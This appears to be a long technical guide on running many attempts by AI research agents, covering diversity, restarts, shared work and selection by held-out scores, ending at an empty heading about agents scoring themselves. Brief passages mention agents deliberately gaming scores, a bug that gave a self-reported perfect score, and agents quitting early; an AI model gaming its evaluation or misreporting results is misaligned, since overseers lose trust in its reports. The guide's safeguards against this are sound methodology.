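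To see whether the agents' ideas had narrowed, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, combining several models, and *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They tracked the Shannon entropy of the mix over time, which is 0 if all nine agents are working on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each is working on a different one. Without assigned directions, entropy collapsed quickly as the agents concentrated on self-training and a few other families. Assigning directions largely prevented this.

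More detailed guidance worked less well. In smaller trials during development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the agents made much less progress with them. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible did not work. An agent with only a vague direction could drop such an idea after an early bad result. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also made the agents do worse.

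The agents in each team shared their findings, so they were not independent, and each team counts as one attempt in best-of-n. The comparison of assigned and unassigned directions therefore has only one attempt of each kind, and luck could account for part of the difference. Sharing may also have contributed to the narrowing, because agents that see a promising result tend to build on it. The experiment is good evidence that vague directions can keep a team from converging on one idea, but it doesn't measure how much they would help nine agents working alone.

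### When more diverse ideas did not lead to better results

A follow-up with newer agents found no benefit from diversity. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to correct ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as deceiving users or revealing private information. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard. How broadly a team explored was unrelated to how much it improved the models. Ideas became slightly less diverse over time while scores kept rising.

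They also started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced safety researchers, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Each of those runs had a single starting idea, so this comparison tested whether people choose better starting points than the agents do, not whether spreading agents over several directions helps.

The 2026 *FML-bench* study measured diversity across 324 runs by six kinds of research agent, all using the same language model. It grouped similar versions of the code that an agent tried and counted the groups. The number of groups per version was almost uncorrelated with the final improvement (a correlation of 0.012). Agents that moved further from the starting code did slightly better (a correlation of 0.115), while those that scattered their changes in many directions did slightly worse.

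This is a reason not to treat variety as a goal in itself, but it concerns variety within one run. Eight attempts could each follow a single idea and still cover eight different ideas between them. The study also pools tasks whose typical improvements range from almost nothing to over 0.9, which can hide relationships within a task. Evidence from other studies is mixed. The original *FML-bench* paper from 2025 found that, with the same language model, agents that explored more widely tended to do better. *Open-Endedness Bench* likewise found more new ideas in the later half of the better runs.

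The 2026 study suggests when breadth helps. An agent that keeps only changes that improve its score ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth on tasks where most changes did nothing. The researchers then built an agent that starts this way and branches out only when its progress stalls. It had the highest average improvement, 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the other six. That margin is modest, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that differences between the leading agents on this benchmark are small relative to the variation between repeated runs. For best-of-n, it is likewise sensible to let the agent use its preferred approach first and vary the directions if those attempts stall in the same place.

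### Blind spots that models share

The benefit of running a second model to avoid the first one's habits depends on how often it succeeds on tasks where the first one fails. Iyengar measured this on the 128 maths problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B. Dividing the attempts between the two models added 1.6 percentage points to coverage, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures were unrelated.

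Mostly the same problems were hard for both models. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and both solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Across the pairs of models in the study, assuming that failures were unrelated overstated the gain by up to about 7 points. The models are old and were answering short questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to research agents.

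A second model's average success rate is a poor guide to its value. Take the earlier example, where one model has a p of 0.6 on half of the tasks and 0 on the rest, and suppose you replace four of its eight attempts with attempts by another model:

| Second model | Its average success rate | Coverage with four attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 30% on the first half, 0% on the second | 15% | 49.7% |
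| Solves 20% on the first half, 5% on the second | 12.5% | 59% |

The first model alone reaches almost 50% with eight attempts. Adding the more accurate second model doesn't improve this because it fails on the same tasks, but adding the less accurate one raises the result by 9 points because it sometimes solves tasks that the first model never solves.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared mistakes across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

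Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that switching between leading models may add less variety than expected, though the data predate today's models and don't include long tasks.

The study measures whether two models that both fail make the same mistake, which doesn't affect coverage. Shared mistakes matter mainly when the selector is a vote or a judge, because they can lead either one to pick a wrong answer. For coverage, the figure to look for in a pilot is how often the second model succeeds on tasks where the first one failed every time.

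### Failures that a fresh attempt can fix

Many failures are due to chance rather than a lack of ability or a bad habit. Lee studied cases in which a model succeeded in some of its three runs at a task and failed in others. The model and task were the same, so only chance separated the successful runs from the failed ones.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Successful runs stayed closer to this list than failed runs, but the difference only became clear towards the end, and the two groups looked alike during the first half. Once an agent had used a tool outside the list, the chance that its next tool was also outside the list rose by about 23 percentage points. Lee describes this as a gradual drift away from the usual solution path.

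This fits with the finding by Bjarnason and colleagues that two attempts usually diverge almost immediately, but the early differences in Lee's data did not reveal which attempts would fail. The direction of cause and effect is less certain than Lee suggests, because an agent may start trying unusual tools after it has already run into trouble.

Lee estimates that a user could check each run when it is three-quarters complete, restart the third that have drifted furthest, and raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this. The estimate assumes that a restarted run stays as close to the usual path as successful runs do, which an ordinary restart can't guarantee. About 49% of all runs succeeded, so the gain from an ordinary restart may be closer to 4 or 5 points. The method also needs several successful runs to identify the usual path, and a user with a new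 research problem won't have those.

If an agent has succeeded on a task even once, further attempts with the same setup can succeed too. When success and failure are about equally likely, the chance that at least one of three fresh attempts succeeds is 88%. Changing the prompt or the model at that point could lower that chance.

### Examining a batch of failed attempts

When you have results on many tasks, the first step is to count those where every attempt failed and compare that count with the number you would expect if all tasks were equally hard. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeds 30% of the time overall. If every attempt had a 30% chance of success, only about one task would have no successes. If ten tasks have none, more attempts of the same kind will mostly fail on those ten too.

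The count is less informative for a single task. If n attempts all fail, the success rate p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. This approximates the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. It is accurate for large n and a little too high for small n: after eight failures it gives 38%, while the exact limit is 31%. Ruling out a success rate above 5% would take about 60 attempts, all failing, which would cost $6,300 at $105 per attempt. Reading the logs of the existing attempts is much cheaper.

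The first step is to label each attempt with its main approach, such as the data it used or the method it tried. A useful summary of the labels is the *effective number* of approaches, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each approach's share of the attempts. If six of eight attempts used one approach and two used another, the effective number is 1/(0.75² + 0.25²), or 1.6. Bay and Yearick apply the same formula to answers. Their small Llama model gave 256 answers to each maths problem, but the effective number of different answers was typically only about 13.

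The next step is to record why each attempt failed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) provides a list of causes that can be used for this, divided into three groups. Reasoning failures include ignoring an instruction or working from the wrong information. Control failures include stopping too early and repeating the same step. Action failures happen when the agent calls a tool incorrectly or the tool breaks.

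In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well agents judge scientific ideas, a language model sorted 615 failed runs by main cause. Reasoning errors accounted for 37.7%, problems with tools or finding information for 36.3%, and stopping too early for 8.6%. Someone with these results would check the tools before running more attempts, since a broken tool can affect every attempt in the same way.

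*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 runs and found four failure patterns that recurred across model families. Agents acted on guesses without checking, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, let irrelevant data mislead them, and made execution errors when a task became complicated. If all the failures in a batch follow one of these patterns, an instruction that addresses it, such as "inspect the data format before writing code", is easier to try than a new model.

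The logs usually point towards one of a few responses:

| What the logs show | Likely reason | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt hits the same technical obstacle | A fault in the tools, files or time limit | Fix the fault and run again |
| Most attempts use the same approach and stall at a similar score | A habit of the model | Assign different directions or first steps |
| Attempts use different approaches and none comes close | The task is beyond this agent, or the check is faulty | Test the check, then try another model or an easier version of the task |
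| Some attempts succeed or come close, and the others go wrong at different points | Drift or bad luck | Run more attempts with the same setup |

These are rules of thumb, and no study has tested the table as a whole. If you vary the directions, the weak-to-strong experiment suggests keeping them vague, with one sentence per attempt and no prescribed steps. Some attempts should also have no direction, because the agent's usual approach may be the best one.

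A new prompt or model changes p, so the old pilot no longer predicts coverage. After eight failures with one setup, three or four attempts with a different one can show whether the change helped, provided the effect is large. If the new setup has a p of 0.5, four attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time. If its p is only 0.1, all four will fail about two times in three, and the user will learn very little about whether the change helped.

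## Deciding between new attempts, longer attempts and shared work

A user with a fixed number of computing hours can start fresh attempts, let one attempt run longer, or let attempts build on each other's results. The choice depends largely on how useful the unfinished attempt is. Starting fresh discards a half-built solution that works, but letting a stuck agent continue wastes the remaining hours.

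### When a restart pays

Suppose the logs of earlier runs show that an agent tends to succeed early or not at all. Of all its attempts, 5% succeed after one hour, 15% after two, 15% after three, 5% after four, 4% after six and 6% after twelve. The other half never succeed. The user has 12 hours, can recognise a success, and stops every attempt that reaches a set time limit:

| Time limit per attempt | Success within the limit | At least one success in 12 hours | Average hours until the first success |
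|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 46% | 20.0 |
| 2 hours | 20% | 74% | 9.8 |
| 3 hours | 35% | 82% | 7.9 |
| 4 hours | 40% | 78% | 8.5 |
| 6 hours | 44% | 69% | 10.5 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 15.9 |

The third column uses the coverage formula. Twelve hours leave room for four 3-hour attempts, and 1 − 0.65^4 is 82%. The last column assumes that the user keeps restarting until an attempt succeeds:

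**average hours until the first success = average length of an attempt / chance of success within the limit**

With a 3-hour limit, an attempt lasts 2.75 hours on average, because some succeed sooner, so the average total time per success is 2.75/0.35, or about 7.9 hours. A 12-hour limit is worse in this example because most of the time goes to attempts that are stuck. A 1-hour limit is worse still because it cuts off nearly every attempt that was about to succeed.

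The same logs can be used to decide whether to continue an attempt that is already running. After four hours, 60% of attempts are still unfinished, and only 10% of all attempts succeed after that. An unfinished attempt therefore has a 17% chance of succeeding in the remaining eight hours. Using those eight hours for two new 4-hour attempts gives a 64% chance that at least one succeeds.

Restarting helps only if an attempt's chance of succeeding in the next hour falls as the attempt gets older. If that chance stays constant, restarting only wastes the setup time. If it rises, restarting does harm: for example, an agent that needs eight hours of steady work will never finish if each attempt is limited to four.

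Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out the theory in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomised program that always gives a correct answer but takes an unpredictable time to find it. They proved that if you know the distribution of running times, restarting at one well-chosen fixed limit gives the lowest possible average time. If you know nothing about the distribution, they recommend runs of these lengths:

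1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two failed runs of the same length, the schedule starts one twice as long. By the end of the first 8-hour run, it has spent eight hours on each run length. Its average time is longer than the best fixed limit's by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that best time, and no other schedule that doesn't use the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the example, the first seven runs take 12 hours and have a 69% chance of including a success, compared with 82% for the best limit and 50% for a single long attempt.

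Users with many related tasks can do better by computing one restart schedule for the whole set from the running times on earlier tasks. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* gives methods for doing this. For a research agent, this means recording when each pilot attempt reached an acceptable score. Some pilot attempts have to run to the full time limit, because an attempt stopped after four hours provides no information about hour ten.

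The theory assumes that the user can recognise a success and that nothing from a failed run is worth keeping. Both assumptions are doubtful for research, where scores are often continuous and a failed attempt may produce useful code.

### Many short attempts on RE-Bench

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found that new attempts kept raising the best score on RE-Bench, its set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. The agent can usually see its score while it works. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr, 2026) reports that METR staff had expected repeated attempts by models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stop helping quite soon. Early data seemed to show a slight levelling off between 12 and 20 attempts, but this disappeared when they had more data.

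A single attempt typically leveled off, partly because of how the agent spent its time. As joelbkr points out, a simple program could run independent attempts one after another and submit the one with the highest visible score. From outside, that would look like one long attempt that keeps improving.

METR's later tests divide the time budget into short runs and keep the best result. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), a 1-hour result is the best of two 30-minute runs, a 2-hour result is the best of four, and so on. METR chose 30 minutes after a small amount of experimentation. On this measure, the open model DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 hours to match what OpenAI's o1 achieved in one hour. METR left out one of the seven tasks because models often did well on it through lucky guesses at numbers, which gives best-of-n an unfair advantage.

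The models in these experiments are old, and today's agents have less to gain from repetition on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page converts METR's published run logs to pass or fail and lists success rates of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% for Claude Opus 4.5.

An attempt can also level off because the agent stops working. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a small model, joelbkr notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Telling such an agent to use its remaining time costs less than a new attempt, so it makes sense to try that first.

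### Why the returns are logarithmic at best

Even when the best score keeps rising, each further improvement takes more attempts than the last. According to a remark at the foot of joelbkr's post, algorithms like best-of-n should have logarithmic returns at best, so each doubling of attempts adds at most a constant amount, and probably somewhat less.

The reason is mathematical. Let X be the score of one attempt and t any positive number. By Jensen's inequality, e^(t × expected best score) is at most the expected value of e^(t × best score). The largest of n positive numbers can't exceed their sum, so that expected value is at most n times the average of e^(tX). Taking logarithms gives:

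**expected best of n ≤ [ln n + ln(average of e^(tX))] / t**

The limit depends on the number of attempts, n, only through ln n. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best choice of t lowers the limit to the mean plus σ√(2 ln n). For such scores, the second attempt adds an average of 0.56 standard deviations to the best score, going from 8 attempts to 16 adds 0.34, and going from 32 to 64 adds 0.27.

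The argument fails if extremely good results are common enough that the average of e^(tX) is infinite for every positive t. This may be true of some kinds of research, where rare breakthroughs are worth far more than everything else. But if the score has a maximum, as accuracy does, the average is always finite. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows the usual pattern in data from five programming and mathematics benchmarks, where coverage rose with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

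METR (2026) explains why running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if the agent can improve a program more cheaply than a person for the first $1,000. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. If agents can reach only the low ones, a second fresh run picks mostly the same apples, and a run that continues from the first finds few left within reach.

METR tested this with six long runs, costing over $10,000 in total, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to improve steadily, but their gains disappeared when METR remeasured their final programs. A rising best-so-far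 score is therefore a weak reason to continue an attempt when measurements are noisy.

### AIRA2 and the case for shared work

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that gave better results when its agents built on earlier solutions. The researchers tested it on 30 of the MLE-bench data-science competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. The score is the percentile rank, the percentage of human competitors the system would have beaten.

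The full system uses a form of evolutionary search. Eight agents each have their own graphics processor (GPU), and a central program stores every solution with its score. Whenever an agent becomes free, the program gives it an earlier solution to improve, usually one of the best so far. In 15% of cases, it gives the agent two solutions to combine.

In the comparison system, the same eight agents write every solution from scratch. After submitting one, an agent starts again with no memory of it. When time runs out, the system keeps the best solution. The researchers call this best-of-K, where K is the number of solutions the agents finish, so K is lower on tasks with slow training. Both systems choose the final solution using data whose answers the agents can't see.

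| System (all with Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, evolutionary search | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs, evolutionary search | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs, every solution from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 1 GPU, evolutionary search | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gap of almost 11 points at 72 hours is better evidence than the gap of 8 at 24 hours. Between 24 and 72 hours, evolutionary search on eight GPUs gained 4.2 points and fresh solutions gained 1.2.

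Hambardzumyan and colleagues are too harsh on best-of-K if the user pays by the GPU-hour. They conclude that it effectively wastes seven of its eight GPUs, because it levels off after about nine hours at the score that one GPU reaches eventually. But nine hours on eight GPUs cost the same as 72 hours on one, and the scores were about the same. Up to that point, fresh solutions were no worse value than a single agent improving its own work. After that, the eight agents wasted GPU time on new solutions that were rarely better than the best one they already had.

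Evolutionary search also benefited from having several agents. At 24 GPU-hours, eight agents were 3.1 points ahead of one, and at 144 GPU-hours they were 7.5 points ahead. The researchers fitted a formula to the scores of one, two, four and eight agents (N) over time (t, in hours):

**P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)**

P is the percentile rank, and the formula matches the published scores when the logarithms are base 10. One agent running for 24 hours has a g of 1.35 and a predicted rank of 57, compared with the measured 56.8. Because g is a product of two logarithms, adding agents and adding time both have diminishing returns. For a fixed number of GPU-hours C = N × t, g is largest when the two are balanced so that 2.631t equals 4.854N, which makes the best number of agents about √(0.54C).

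Under the formula, the best use of 72 GPU-hours is six agents running for 12 hours each, with a predicted rank of about 68, compared with 63 for one agent running for 72 hours. The predicted rank is also 68 for eight agents running for nine hours each, so the exact split matters little. Doubling the budget multiplies the best number of agents by about 1.4.

The formula applies to agents that share solutions, and its constants depend on the model. For the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers kept the constant 4.854 and refitted the other two using runs with one or two agents. The refitted formula predicted the scores of eight agents with a typical error of 3.6 points, but its best split is three agents for 24 hours instead of six for 12. It also predicted a score of about 62 for eight agents after three hours, but they reached 71.7. The formula is more useful for ruling out extreme splits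 than for choosing between similar ones.

The table also suggests a way to get some of the benefits of both arrangements. Four GPUs did as well as eight at 24 and 72 hours, so someone with eight could run two separate teams of four and keep the better result, with little loss in the quality of each team's work. This would count as best-of-two, not best-of-eight.

### Fresh programs against edited ones at equal cost

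Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that sharing helped. GPT-5 proposed ideas for improving the training of a small language model, and a second program carried out each idea and measured the result. One version produced 80, 160 or 240 independent ideas. The other worked in three rounds of 80, and after the first round it based some ideas on earlier successes and asked for others that differed from those already tried. The two versions performed similarly in the first round, and the one with feedback did clearly better in the second.

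With more rounds of feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. On a second task, Sonnet found the best solution of all in an early round and spent the remaining rounds trying variations that were no better.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found much less need for evolutionary search. They compared ShinkaEvolve, which chooses earlier programs for both quality and variety, with two simple methods. One asks a model for independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model randomly selected earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

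Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple methods, independent programs and random selection, with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems, on a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and random selection did so on six. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. On ten programming-contest problems with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest this may be because a strictly sequential search can commit to a poor path early. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so luck may explain some of the differences.

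Over 24 hours on each of ten data-science competitions, programs written independently matched or beat AIDE, an agent designed for such work, on only two. The method that gave the model randomly chosen working programs as examples did so on six. Since random examples were enough for this, much of the benefit of sharing may come from not having to work out again how to load data, train and predict, which every entry must do.

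In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested the simplest form of building on earlier work. They always asked the model to edit the best program so far, and replaced that program when an edit scored at least as well. They compared this with repeatedly editing the original program, using the same number of model responses and three runs per method.

The effect depended on the problem. In circle packing, where the program has to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible, only versions of the new method reached the top scores. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of numbers, the methods did not differ significantly, and each reached the same best score in at least one run. On a third problem, repeated edits to the original had a high average score, but none of those runs matched the new method's best.

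Gideoni and colleagues' results on the first two problems fit this. Their independent programs reached 2.632 on circle packing, below the 2.636 of the methods that reused programs, but scored highest of the three methods on the sets problem. Small adjustments can improve a good packing, so the best one so far is a useful starting point. On the sets problem, the best program so far was apparently no better a starting point than the original.

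### Choosing at each step

Best-of-n can also operate inside an attempt. At each step, the agent's model proposes several possible actions, and a selector picks one for the agent to carry out. METR used a version of this in its 2025 tests. Its program had the model propose six commands, collected two ratings of each, and ran the command with the highest average rating.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested the idea on Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks that agents solve by typing computer commands. Pass rates rose by 5–10% with four or eight candidates per step, but two candidates made almost no difference. The agents also needed fewer steps and repeated failed commands less often.

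For example, suppose an attempt contains 20 decisions, each with a 5% chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The attempt succeeds 36% of the time. If the selector halves the chance of a mistake, the success rate rises to 60%, about the same as the coverage of two full attempts. With 40 decisions, a single attempt succeeds 13% of the time, two attempts have 24% coverage, and an attempt with a selector succeeds 36% of the time. The selector's advantage grows with the length of the task, provided it can recognise a better action before seeing the result.

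Bhandari and colleagues prove more generally that an attempt improves if, averaged over the situations it reaches, the chosen action leads to success more often than the agent's usual action would. A selector that prefers plausible but worse actions can therefore make every step worse.

Choosing among candidates at each step needs only one working environment, which matters when an agent works on the user's own computer and running eight separate attempts may be impossible. But at every step the model has to write all the candidates and the selector has to read them, so the researchers regard the method as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach. Their selectors were also stronger than the models they guided. Kimi K3, one of the selectors, solves about 88% of the tasks by itself, while the agents started from 47% and 73%. For a user with access to the stronger model, having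 it do the whole task is a better first option.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

Most of these differences depend on how quickly the agent gets reliable feedback, how often it gets stuck, and whether it can reuse partial results. Shared work needs a trustworthy score throughout, because the score determines which solutions the agents develop further, while independent attempts need one only at the end. If a proper evaluation takes days or requires an expert, agents sharing work will have little to guide them, and the user is better off running a few separate attempts and choosing carefully among them.

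Slow experiments cause a similar problem. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that on the most demanding MLE-bench tasks, an agent that waits for each experiment to finish tests only about 1 to 20 solutions a day. Several agents working in parallel can test more, but each line of work still has time for only a few improvements.

When fast feedback is available, the next thing to check is whether a failed attempt left anything reusable. Working code, cleaned data or a solution that small changes can improve all favour building on earlier results. If most failures come from a wrong basic idea, a fresh start is safer, because earlier results may lead the next attempt back to the same idea.

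An agent can also save versions of its work and return to an earlier one. In *ScienceFlow*, the agent regularly decides whether to continue from its current files or restore an earlier version, and whether to keep or change its direction. It can therefore abandon a bad idea without losing the earlier code. Its 24-hour runs won medals in 70.2% of the MLE-bench competitions on average.

A user who doesn't know which kind of task this is can start several fresh attempts and then continue the most promising one or two, at the risk of stopping the wrong ones. Evolutionary search also starts with fresh attempts, because its first solutions have nothing to build on. In Lee's records of tool-using agents, successful and failed runs looked alike during the first half, so a ranking after one hour of a ten-hour task may be close to random. The user can run pilot attempts to the end to check whether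 early scores predict final ones. If they don't, the user should let each attempt finish or stop them all at the same time limit.

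## Choosing by a score the agent could not see

If the task has a numerical measure, such as accuracy on labelled examples, the obvious choice is the attempt with the highest validation score, which is a score on examples set aside from training. *RelAgent* (2026) chooses this way among five runs of an agent that writes prediction programs for databases. However, each agent has already tuned its work to that score. A score on examples the agent could not see is fairer, but the user has to set those examples aside before the first attempt starts.

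### Splitting the data before the first attempt

Suppose a user has 10,000 labelled examples and wants a model that classifies new ones as accurately as possible. The user divides them at random into four sets:

| Set | Examples | What the agent gets | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,000 | Examples and labels | Training models |
| Search | 1,000 | Only a score for each version it submits | Feedback during an attempt |
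| Selection | 1,000 | Nothing | Choosing among finished attempts |
| Final test | 1,000 | Nothing | Measuring the chosen attempt, once |

Every attempt uses the same split. If each agent made its own, one might get easier validation examples and score higher for work of the same quality. A random split only suits examples that are unrelated to each other. In a forecasting task, the search, selection and test sets should come from later dates than the training set. If the data include several scans per patient, each patient's scans should all go in the same set, because otherwise a model can score well by recognising the patients.

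The labels of the last three sets stay outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can't train on them, whether by mistake or on purpose. (Hiding labels stops only some kinds of deliberate gaming.)

The agent submits a program or a trained model, and the user's own code runs it elsewhere and computes the score. The same code scores every attempt, so a bug in one agent's scoring can't determine which attempt is kept. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found such a bug in an MLE-bench competition about predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. An agent's program stored the true outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function then returned an error of 0.0, a perfect result, whatever the program predicted. The model was unremarkable, but selecting by self-reported scores would have kept it over every other attempt.

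After all attempts finish, the user scores each submission once on the selection set and keeps the best. The search scores are less suitable because some agents tune to them more than others. Suppose one agent submitted 200 equally good versions of its program and another submitted 20. At 80% accuracy, chance alone would raise the first agent's best search score by about 3.5 points and the second's by 2.4, so the first would look about a point better only because it submitted more versions.

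The last step is to open the test set and score the chosen attempt. Its selection score is too high on average, because it won partly through luck that doesn't carry over to fresh examples. The test set can be used this way only once, because a user who compares the test scores of several attempts and switches to the best one has turned it into another selection set.

The test set is needed only to measure how good the result is. A user who only wants the best of eight models can add the test set's 1,000 examples to the selection set and choose more reliably.

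### How much the best score overstates

The tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to be too high is known as the *winner's curse*. Its size depends on the standard error of each score, which for accuracy is:

**standard error = √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of examples]**

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 examples, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. Now suppose 16 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%. The highest of 16 values from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will appear to have an accuracy of about 82.2%. The extra 2.2 points are pure luck. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of candidates and examples:

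| Selection examples | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Using four times as many examples halves the overstatement. The number of candidates matters much less. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raises the overstatement by about 70%, and going from 16 to 50 raises it by less than 30%.

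These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent. If all candidates answer the same examples, a hard batch lowers every score together, which does not affect the ranking. With independent errors, two candidates at 80% accuracy would disagree (one right, the other wrong) on 32% of the examples. If they disagree on only 16%, the overstatement for 16 candidates falls from 2.2 to 1.6 points.

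So it is better to score every attempt on the same examples, even when scoring is expensive. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares two ways of using a fixed number of scoring examples. One test used eight configurations of a small language model and 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was on average 3.1 points higher than the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points. Across all the paper's comparisons, sharing the questions made the excess a median of 4.9 times smaller. Part of the benefit comes from each candidate answering more questions.

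Real candidates usually differ in quality, which makes the winner's lead partly genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for the genuine part:

**genuine share of the lead = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the noise)**

Here the lead is the distance between the best score and the average score of all candidates. Suppose the true accuracies of 16 candidates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points around 80%. A perfect selector would pick a candidate 3.5 points above the average. Selection sets of different sizes give these averages:

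| Selection examples | Winner's apparent lead | Genuine share | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 20% | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 71% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 96% | 3.5 | 0.1 |

With 1,000 examples, the user loses only half a point compared with perfect selection. With 100 examples, the user still does better than with a random pick but gets less than half of the available gain, even though the apparent gain in the score is huge.

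A user without a final test set can apply the formula in reverse. They subtract the noise variance, calculated from the standard error, from the variance of the observed scores to estimate the variance of true quality. Multiplying the winner's lead by the genuine share then gives a more realistic estimate of that lead. In Hu and Tang's experiments with selection sets of 16 items, the uncorrected leads were off by 5.0 points on average. The correction reduced this to 0.6, although the estimate from any single run was imprecise. *Valuing Winners* (2026) examines similar corrections for randomised experiments. Some overshoot when candidates are nearly tied, and corrections are typically unnecessary when one candidate is far ahead. Fresh test examples are safer if the user has them.

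### When candidates are too close to rank

Suppose attempt A classifies 820 of the 1,000 selection examples correctly and attempt B 800. Whether the 2-point lead means anything depends on how often the two disagree, since the examples that both got right or both got wrong don't separate them. When the lead is small, a good approximation is:

**standard error of the lead = √(number of disagreements) / number of examples**

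If A alone was right on 60 examples and B alone on 40, there are 100 disagreements and the standard error is 1.0 point. A's lead is 2 points, twice the standard error, which is fairly good evidence that A is better. If the counts are 160 and 140, the lead is the same but its standard error is 1.7 points, and luck could easily explain it.

A lead of two standard errors is weaker evidence when the leader is the best of many candidates. If 16 candidates all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, their scores on 1,000 examples would spread over about 4.5 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would usually look convincing, even though the candidates were equally good.

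A sensible rule is to treat every candidate within two standard errors of the leader as tied, and to pick among them on other grounds, such as running cost or how easy the code is to check. The user can also score the tied candidates on new examples. If two candidates disagree on 10% of examples, it takes about 4,000 examples for a true lead of one point to equal two standard errors, and 16,000 for a lead of half a point. This extra testing is often not worth the effort, because choosing wrongly between two nearly equal candidates makes little difference.

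Adding examples to the selection set reduces only random error, so the ranking can still be wrong if the set differs from the data the model will be used on later. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that agents' local validation scores were only 72.2% accurate as a guide to test performance, and attributes this to differences between the data sets and to overfitting. In *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (2026), a language model wrote programs that create new input variables for tables of data, and the system kept the program with the best validation score. On small data sets, the gain was considerably larger on the validation set than on the test set, but the gap became negligible above about 40,000 examples.

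### What happened when agents scored themselves

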